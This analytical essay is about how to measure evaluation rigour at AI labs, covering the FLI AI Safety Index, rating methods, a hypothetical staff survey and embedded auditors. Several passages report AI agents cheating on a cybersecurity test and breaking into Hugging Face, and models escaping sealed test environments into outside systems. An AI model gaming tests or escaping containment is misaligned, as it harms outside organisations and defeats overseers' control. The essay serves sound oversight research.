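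The grading scale also combines different things in each level: the quality of the tests, the amount of outside review and the company's control over serious harm. An A requires "no serious harm potential". A lab whose excellent tests showed that its model could help someone make a biological weapon would fall short of an A, while a lab with a weak model could meet the harm condition without testing anything. This is a serious flaw in a measure of evaluation rigour, because rigorous tests are the most likely to find a danger that exists.

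The panel also graded the domain as a whole, not each indicator separately, so readers cannot work out a score for the tests alone. A C+ could mean that a company's tests are good but lack outside review, or that its tests are mediocre but it offers a generous bug bounty.

### Poor practice or poor disclosure

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the main weakness of its evidence, which is that companies control what they disclose. The institute therefore finds it "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". It also says it "cannot independently verify individual company claims and must assume official reports are truthful".

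The elicitation indicator has this problem because it measures how clearly a company explains its methods. Suppose one lab spends three months trying to make its model reveal dangerous abilities but publishes only a paragraph, while another spends a week and describes every step over ten pages. The second lab would score higher on this indicator, although the first lab's tests were probably more rigorous.

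Missing information is just as difficult to handle. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the sheet has only "No public mention". Z.ai's answer is direct evidence about its practice, whereas the other three entries show only that the staff found nothing. All four companies got an F for risk assessment, which may well be right, but the evidence for it is stronger for Z.ai.

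Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret a lack of public information when they graded companies' governance. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. A lack of reports can mean that a company treats critics well or that its critics are afraid to speak. PEI has the same problem when it counts protests after an election.

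A company can also be criticised for disclosing more than its competitors. OpenAI said that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. The institute rightly reports this as a gap in OpenAI's safety practices, since a dangerous model could cause harm inside the company. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not say when their outside tests took place, so nobody could criticise them for the timing. If companies learn that honest answers lower their grades, the next survey will be less informative.

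Companies do have some incentive to answer the institute's survey, because answering is itself one of the 37 indicators. A company that doesn't answer gets no credit for practices it hasn't made public, and it also does worse on information sharing.

Mistral told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models. Like several of the Chinese companies, it releases models that anyone can download and modify. The objection may have some merit for indicators that assume a company controls its model after release, but it is weak for risk assessment. A company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, so testing before release is more important. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey, according to NDTV.

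### Disagreement, strictness and shared evidence

Readers can see little of the panel's disagreement. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only the averages, with no range or margin of error. It also does not report how many reviewers graded each domain. A C+ could mean that four reviewers all chose C+, or that they chose A, B, D+ and D.

The institute reports domain results only as letter grades, which hides further differences between labs. It says OpenAI now leads in risk assessment, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in that domain. The published scores suggest that a C+ covers any average from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so OpenAI's lead could be anywhere from 0.01 to nearly 0.4.

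The institute could fix this without saying who gave which grade. V-Dem, for example, publishes anonymous ratings and a range for every score. The institute has only seven reviewers and their names are public, so readers might guess who gave each anonymous grade. Publishing just a range for each domain and the number of reviewers behind it would reveal much less.

Each reviewer in the index grades all nine companies, so a strict reviewer lowers every company's grade by a similar amount and changes the rankings within a domain very little. Differences in strictness matter more in V-Dem, where most experts rate only one country.

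Reviewers' strictness matters more when readers compare domains or editions. The institute calls existential safety the weakest domain across the industry. The low grades may reflect the labs' actual performance, stricter reviewers than in other domains, or both. The index has no anchoring vignettes that could separate these explanations. The institute could add one with little extra work by including the same description of an invented company in every edition's grading sheets.

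Reviewers can also disagree because they are free to choose how much weight to give each indicator. Two reviewers may agree on every fact about Meta but give it different grades because one cares most about internal tests and the other about outside review. The institute acknowledges that this freedom is in tension with consistency. With fixed weights, however, a trivial indicator could count as much as an essential one.

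Averaging the grades differently would not correct errors that all the reviewers share, and such errors are likely because everyone on the panel reads the same sheets. If a company overstates in its system card how rigorously it tested a model, or the staff overlook an important document, the mistake can affect every grade. Some reviewers may know enough from other sources to correct it, but the institute picked people without conflicts of interest, which tends to exclude those who have recently worked on a company's tests.

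The panel may also share an outlook. Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risks of AI, Russell directs a centre devoted to keeping AI compatible with human interests, and Revanur campaigns for regulation. A panel that included specialists who doubt the danger, or engineers who run such tests for a living, might have graded differently. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. The reviewers' concern about AI doesn't make their grades wrong, and people who worry about a danger often know the most about it.

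Anyone can read the evidence that the index's reviewers received, which is better than anything comparable in V-Dem or PEI and lets readers find mistakes. For example, the institute's findings describe OpenAI as the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use of the model, but the grading sheet also has an answer for Meta, whose testers finished before broad internal use. The institute also praises Meta for a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks, but the sheet describes a programme for privacy and security problems only.

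### Ratings based on fixed criteria

Other projects reduce the role of personal judgement by scoring companies against fixed criteria. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. Its assessment of twelve frameworks uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

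Because SaferAI uses fixed weights, readers can see how each criterion affects the total, which they can't do with the index's domain grades. But SaferAI covers less than the index because it rates only the commitments in a company's framework. A company can promise rigorous tests without running them, or run better tests than its framework requires.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also draws on SaferAI's work. Its safety-frameworks domain uses SaferAI's four categories and some evidence that SaferAI supplied, but the index's reviewers decide the grades. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic got a B- for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The four companies without a framework got a D- or an F. Agreement between SaferAI's ranking of the frameworks and the index's would be only weak evidence that either is right, because they share categories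 and evidence.

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere publish an index that explicitly measures what AI companies disclose, without mixing in their practices. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes a checklist of 100 indicators, which the team applied to 13 developers of foundation models, the large models on which other AI products are built. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was 40 out of 100, and companies disclosed least about topics such as training data. Stanford University (2025) reports that companies fell into three clusters, scoring around 75, 35 and 15, and that IBM ranked first.

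This design avoids much of the difficulty of rating hidden conditions, because outsiders can check whether a company has published something. But its scores are not safety ratings, since a company could earn credit for fully describing a careless test.

The Transparency Index also shows how a change of standards can distort a trend. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes several companies as less transparent, including Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31. But the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, and the team made several of them harder to satisfy, so part of the fall may come from the stricter standard. Readers know that the standard changed, and someone could measure the effect by applying the old indicators to the new documents. This check isn't available when a panel of experts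 becomes stricter without noticing, because there is no earlier version of the standard to reapply.

In 2023, before the index existed, 15 researchers scored the safety policies of leading AI companies. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, because companies have since rewritten their policies and developed new kinds of tests. The exercise also had the same limitation as SaferAI's ratings, because the researchers judged what companies had written down.

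### Surveys of what labs should do

Some expert surveys about AI labs collect opinions on what labs should do rather than ratings of the labs. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts which safety practices they thought companies trying to build human-level AI should adopt, and 51 responded. Nearly all respondents agreed that labs should test their models for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit them.

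This survey is closer to an opinion poll than to V-Dem, because the researchers wanted to know what the experts thought. An expert can judge whether audits are a good idea without knowing what happens inside any company. The 41 people who did not respond may have held different views.

Such a survey can help researchers choose items for a rating because it shows which practices experts consider important. It cannot be used to rate the labs themselves, since it does not measure whether they follow those practices. For example, the experts supported audits, but three years later the AI Safety Index found no independent review of safety evaluations at any of the nine companies.

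## Whether a survey could rate evaluation rigour inside AI labs

No one appears to have published a survey in which lab staff or outside evaluators rate how rigorously AI labs test their models. A few projects come close. One is an anonymous staff survey that AIWI, a non-profit that promotes protections for AI employees, developed with Coventry University in England. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover the concerns staff might raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how their companies handle concerns. All questions are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI plans to publish a report but tells participants "We do not compare or rank companies". The results could therefore show that staff find it hard to report a weak test without showing which labs have weak tests.

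*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a government-commissioned report on safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies, but the report did not score the labs. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute sends a questionnaire to the companies themselves and invites each to "showcase" its practices (*FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey*, 2025). Such official answers are weak evidence of what individual employees think.

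Among outside evaluators, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has the plan closest to such a survey. METR (2025) proposed to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, and to combine the results into assessments of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in a pilot, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report was one team's written assessment rather than a survey in which a panel of raters answered the same items.

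The design that follows is therefore analysis. Nobody has tried it, and its ratings and example labs are invented.

### Splitting evaluation rigour into parts

Well-placed people could report on four parts of evaluation rigour.

| Part | What a rater would report | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to draw out a model's full ability | What testers tried before concluding that the model lacked a dangerous ability | Test logs |
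| Time before release | Working days between testers receiving the final version and the release decision | Dates in internal systems |
| Power to delay a release | What managers did the last time a result was alarming or a test was unfinished | Minutes and messages |
| Freedom of outside testers | What they could examine, and what they could publish without approval | Contracts |

Only the first two parts bear directly on whether the lab's own tests could detect a danger. A lab could run excellent tests and ignore the results, which would be a failure of management. Outside testers matter because they may catch what the lab missed. Averaging all four parts would let a generous contract with outside testers make up for weak internal tests, so publishing four separate scores would be better.

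Some of these facts don't require a survey. The grading sheets for the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index give the longest continuous period that any outside tester had with a model before release: two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok 4. Yet xAI got only a D for risk assessment in that edition. The companies supplied these figures themselves, and more time doesn't guarantee rigorous testing. Raters would be most useful for judging what happened during those weeks.

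### One item and two vignettes

An item on the first part could read: "When tests suggested that the lab's newest major model lacked a dangerous ability, what had the testers done to draw that ability out?"

| Level | What the testers did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Tested the model only as ordinary users would receive it, with its refusals in place |
| 1 | Removed or got round the refusals, but used one standard set of prompts and tools |
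| 2 | Also tried other prompts and tools on most of the tests that the model failed |
| 3 | Also read the records of failed attempts and fixed faults that had held the model back |
| 4 | Also trained the model for the tasks, and stopped only when more effort no longer raised its scores |

Raters would choose the highest level for which the testers had taken every step, including those at lower levels. A lab that trained its model for the tasks but never read the records of failed attempts would get a 2. With this rule, raters can place a lab that fits two levels, but the score doesn't show that the lab did something beyond level 2. Raters who don't know would choose a separate "cannot tell" option, so that no one picks the middle level for lack of evidence.

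The levels describe actions because staff may find actions easier to report than opinions. An engineer who would hesitate to call a colleague's work careless could still report that nobody read the records. Researchers would ask about hacking, biology and other dangers separately, since a lab may test for some much more carefully than others.

Two vignettes would help to compare raters' standards:

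- **Lab K** removes its model's refusals and sets it 40 hacking exercises with one standard set of tools. The model fails 30 of them. The testers try new prompts and tools on 15 of the 30, and the model then solves four.
- **Lab M** removes the refusals and tries several prompts and tools on every failed test. Its testers read the records of all the failed biology tests but only a tenth of the failed hacking tests. They repair a broken tool that had stopped the model from finishing. Nobody trains the model for the tasks.

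Each case lies near the line between two levels. Fifteen is half of 30, so a strict rater would give Lab K a 1 and a lenient one might give it a 2. For Lab M, the same raters might choose 2 and 3. Researchers could use these answers to adjust the scores for the real labs. The adjustment would not work if staff judged their own lab more leniently than invented ones, or if they recognised their employer in the description and defended it.

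### Who could answer

Labs face the same trade-off between knowledge and independence as elections do. The people who could answer fall into four groups.

| Group | Access | Interest in the answer | Legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff | Best, at least for their own team's tests | Pay, shares and loyalty favour high marks; grievances favour low ones | Confidentiality terms |
| Former staff | Good up to the day they left | Remaining shares, or a wish to justify leaving | Confidentiality and sometimes non-disparagement terms |
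| Outside evaluators | Whatever the lab agrees to show them | They need labs to invite them back | Contracts that restrict publication |
| Government institutes | Models and some documents, under agreements | Relations with companies, and government policy | The agreements and official secrecy rules |

Current staff know the most about a lab's evaluations, but they also risk the most by criticising them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages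 to outsiders. Even if he is wrong about the reason for the dismissals, staff who have this fear are unlikely to say in a survey that their employer's tests are poor.

Fear does not keep all lab employees silent. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI, two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he had said (Fortune, 2026). But agreeing in public that AI is dangerous is probably easier than saying that colleagues tested a model carelessly.

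Former staff cannot be dismissed, but they can sometimes face legal action. Until May 2024, OpenAI in effect made departing employees sign a permanent non-disparagement agreement or lose their vested shares. CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* reports that the company dropped the practice and released former staff from such terms, except where the promise was mutual. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". A company might treat a rating of 1 out of 4 as disparagement, even though it reveals no trade secret. Former staff's knowledge also goes out of date quickly, because someone who left in January has not seen how the lab tested its summer models.

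Outside evaluators can compare several labs, but they depend on the labs they evaluate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that some of their contracts bar them from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. When METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated an incident at OpenAI, they stood by their findings but acknowledged that a concern about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Few evaluators are so frank about this pressure, and a survey rater under the same pressure could simply choose level 3 instead of level 2.

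Government institutes depend less on the labs for money, though they still rely on their cooperation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release (FedScoop, *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*). But access to a model does not let officials watch how the lab's own staff test it. Officials could draw on experience to rate how much freedom outside testers have, but they would often have to answer "cannot tell" on elicitation.

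The law offers raters limited protection. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki-style overview, dates the whistleblower protections in SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, to 2026. Whistleblower laws typically protect people who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities or within their company. An anonymous score in an academic survey would probably not qualify, so organisers would need legal advice before recruiting raters. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that participants in a 2024 workshop called for legal "safe harbors" for outside evaluators, but staff who rate their employers would need protection too.

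### Why anonymity is harder in a lab

Raters would be harder to keep anonymous in a survey of AI labs than in V-Dem, where a rater could be any of the academics, journalists and lawyers who might know a country's politics. The AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, and perhaps ten people at a given company know how it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons. If the company scored 0 for those tests, its managers would have only those ten people to suspect, and a detail about the rater such as "left in 2026" could be enough to identify them.

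Published averages can also reveal how one person rated a lab. Suppose five employees rate a lab and the published average is 2.0, so their ratings add up to 10. One of them then resigns and drops out of the survey. If the other four repeat their ratings and the new average is 2.5, their ratings also add up to 10. The company knows who resigned, so it can work out that this person gave a 0.

Organisers could reduce the risk by publishing broad bands instead of averages, combining two years of answers, and withholding results for labs with few raters, but each precaution would make the survey less informative. A lab survey probably could not follow V-Dem in publishing individual ratings without names.

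Another method hides the truth even from the organisers. Suppose they ask whether the lab released its newest model before its testers had finished the planned tests. Each respondent privately rolls a die, answers "yes" on a 1 and "no" on a 6 regardless of the facts, and otherwise tells the truth. No single "yes" proves anything, but the organisers can still estimate the share of respondents whose true answer is yes:

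expected share of "yes" answers = 1/6 + (2/3) × true share

If 40 per cent answer "yes", the estimated true share is (0.40 − 0.167) × 1.5, or 35 per cent. The method widens the margin of error, from about 28 percentage points to about 45 with ten respondents and a true share of 30 per cent. It therefore suits a survey of hundreds of staff across the industry much better than one of ten people in a single lab.

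Organisers must also check that respondents are who they claim to be. AIWI recruits through controlled channels and asks trivial questions that only someone inside the organisation could answer. This may keep out pranksters, but it does not show that a respondent works on evaluations rather than in sales. Proof of the respondent's role would show this, but asking for it would create a record that the company might try to obtain in court. In 2024, 13 current and former lab employees asked companies for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and an independent organisation, as Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees* reports. A survey would need something similar to confirm a respondent's job without learning their name.

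### Evaluators as bridge coders

Most employees could rate only one lab, so the survey would need people who know two or more to make ratings of different labs comparable, as bridge coders do for countries in V-Dem. Some evaluators already have this experience. The Future of Life Institute's sheets from December 2025 list the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, as testers of both Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's pilot in early 2026 covered four companies within one month. But no known tester could have linked the Chinese labs with the American ones, because Z.ai named only a Chinese government-affiliated academy as its tester, and the sheets contain nothing on outside testing at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

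The links could also weaken. To protect trade secrets, labs and evaluators have discussed barring people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters. Evaluators could still move from lab to lab, but they would be comparing this year's practice at one with last year's at another.

Employees who change jobs could also serve as bridge coders. Their knowledge of the old lab goes out of date, and they may have left because they disliked how it worked. Researchers could partly allow for these problems by recruiting some people who moved from lab A to lab B and others who moved from B to A.

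### What small numbers do to precision

The table gives the smallest gap between two labs' average ratings that researchers could distinguish from chance with 95 per cent confidence, if individual ratings on the five-level item are typically off by one level. The last column adds an error, typically half a level, that all of a lab's raters share, for example because they are loyal to their employer.

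| Raters per lab | Independent errors only | With a shared error in each lab |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.60 levels | 2.12 levels |
| 5 | 1.24 levels | 1.86 levels |
| 10 | 0.88 levels | 1.64 levels |
| 20 | 0.62 levels | 1.52 levels |

The scale has only four levels. With five raters per lab and an error that the raters share, a survey could at best separate good labs from middling and bad ones. It could not rank all nine labs exactly. Increasing the panel to 20 raters per lab would barely help, and some labs may not have 20 people who know the answer.

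A statistical model like V-Dem's would not make up for such small panels. It would have to estimate four thresholds and a typical error for each rater, but a lab employee might rate only two AI models and two vignettes, so the result would depend heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions.

The small number of labs also makes it hard to check the scores against other evidence. Suppose the scores correlate at 0.76 with an independent measure. With 180 countries, the true correlation would probably lie between 0.69 and 0.82. With nine labs, it could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.95, so the survey might be nearly worthless or excellent.

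### Could the failures of 2026 have served as a check?

Two evaluation failures came to light in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research published their report on the agents in August. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed cybersecurity test environments and then entered the real systems of outside organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes both failures.

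If a survey had collected ratings in the spring, researchers could in principle have checked whether these two labs scored worse than others. The AI Safety Index allows a rough version of this test, because its staff stopped gathering evidence on 3 June. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest overall scores and shared the top grade for risk assessment with Google DeepMind, so on a naive reading the index failed the test.

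That reading is unfair because the number of incidents depends on how much a lab tests as well as on how carefully. Suppose one lab runs 1,000 hacking tests and the model escapes in one of every 500, while another runs 50 and the model escapes in one of every 50. The first lab would have two escapes on average and the second would have one, although the second lab's tests are ten times as likely to end in an escape. A lab that runs no hacking tests would have none. Labs also differ in whether they notice and disclose escapes.

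The incidents also concern containment, which is slightly different from evaluation rigour, because a test could detect a model's hacking ability very well and still let the model out. Researchers would have needed an item on containment, and its wording would have mattered. If they had asked whether the test environments were secure, many of Anthropic's staff might honestly have said yes, because the environments were supposed to be sealed. Staff could have reported what they had done if the item had asked whether anyone had tried to reach the internet from inside a test environment.

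Even a perfect result would have been based on only two labs. Nine labs can be paired in 36 ways, so a survey that ranked them at random would have had about a 3 per cent chance of putting these two at the bottom. Asking staff now about the spring would not help, because they know what happened.

Outside testers can make similar mistakes. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet during other organisations' cyber evaluations, including one by the UK AI Security Institute. An evaluator who rates a lab's containment may therefore work for an organisation with the same problem.

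Reviews of specific claims would make better checks. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But Anthropic had judged that those models had not crossed an early warning threshold, and METR thought it plausible that they had. If Anthropic's staff had rated the strength of that judgment in August, researchers could have compared those ratings with METR's conclusion in November. One comparison would prove little, but a dozen across several labs would begin to show whether staff ratings predict what a well-informed outsider finds.

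Court cases may supply more records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are allegations, but a trial could make internal documents public. Researchers could use those documents for a criterion check only if they had collected and sealed their ratings beforehand. Cases chosen by prosecutors would also probably over-represent failures.

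### What a survey could add, and how labs could game it

A survey is attractive mainly because staff know things that no public document contains, such as whether testers gave up after a day or whether a manager told them to stop while the scores were still rising. A rating also reveals much less than the evidence for it. A company can plausibly argue that describing its training methods would help competitors, but it is harder to argue that publishing a score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 would. And a survey does not need the company's permission, so it could in theory cover labs that refuse to admit auditors.

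Staff at such labs may also be the hardest to reach and the most afraid to respond. If so, the survey would work best at relatively open companies, where outsiders have less need for it.

Scores would become less reliable once they affected sales, investment or regulation. If ten honest employees rate their lab at 1.5 on average and the company persuades five loyal colleagues to join and answer 4, the average rises to 2.33. Angry former staff or a competitor's employees could lower a score in the same way. AIWI partly avoids this problem by not ranking companies and by telling participants that slanting their answers will neither help nor hurt their employer. A survey that published a score for each lab would lose that safeguard.

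Labs could also game the practices themselves. A company that wanted a 4 for elicitation could train its model briefly on a few easy tasks, see no improvement and stop. Its staff could then truthfully choose the top level. Researchers could revise the wording each year to close such gaps, but they would then need to keep asking some of the old questions to compare scores across years.

These problems are less serious if nobody uses the survey to reward or punish companies. Researchers could instead publish results for the industry as a whole, or give each lab's results to auditors as suggestions about where to look.

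### Audits and embedded evaluators

An auditor can read test logs instead of relying on people's memories of them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (the company behind xAI's models) and Nvidia then signed a voluntary White House accord that included work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

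Anthropic has so far gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's independence is open to question because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

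Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed people who build its models to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate depended on unpublished test scores, so no survey could have produced it.

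Readers can't fully check it, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and explain how far they depended on redacted material. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, much as they would have to trust an expert rating, but METR's team had seen far more evidence than the panel behind the AI Safety Index.

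OpenAI's programme is newer and narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at the company studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

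Critics mainly object to the limits on assessors' access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff they speak to. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

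Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but considers it well short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

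An anonymous survey would be most useful where these terms are strictest. Staff could report a problem without going through a list of approved contacts, and the organisers would not need the company to confirm it. But the organisers could not check the logs to find out whether the report was true.

Better access would not settle whether the tests are any good. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test. Time is also a constraint. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. They received more complete transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

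Auditors could adopt the most useful part of the survey design, a common scale with described levels. At the end of each visit, METR or Apollo could state which level of elicitation it found, how confident it was, and which evidence it could not see. A company could then redact the evidence without removing the score. Readers could compare labs assessed by different teams, provided the teams had also rated the same vignettes. METR (2025) tried a related method when reviewing an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. It asked the company to complete a checklist confirming facts on which the argument depended, but could not publish the answers at the time.

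None of this would work unless labs let evaluators publish low scores. For now, labs can set different terms for each evaluator, because the accord is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since published a second essay, on what he thinks AI legislation should include. A law could guarantee evaluators access and the right to publish, but only at the companies it covers. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not signed the accord, and they are also the four labs with the least public evidence about their tests.
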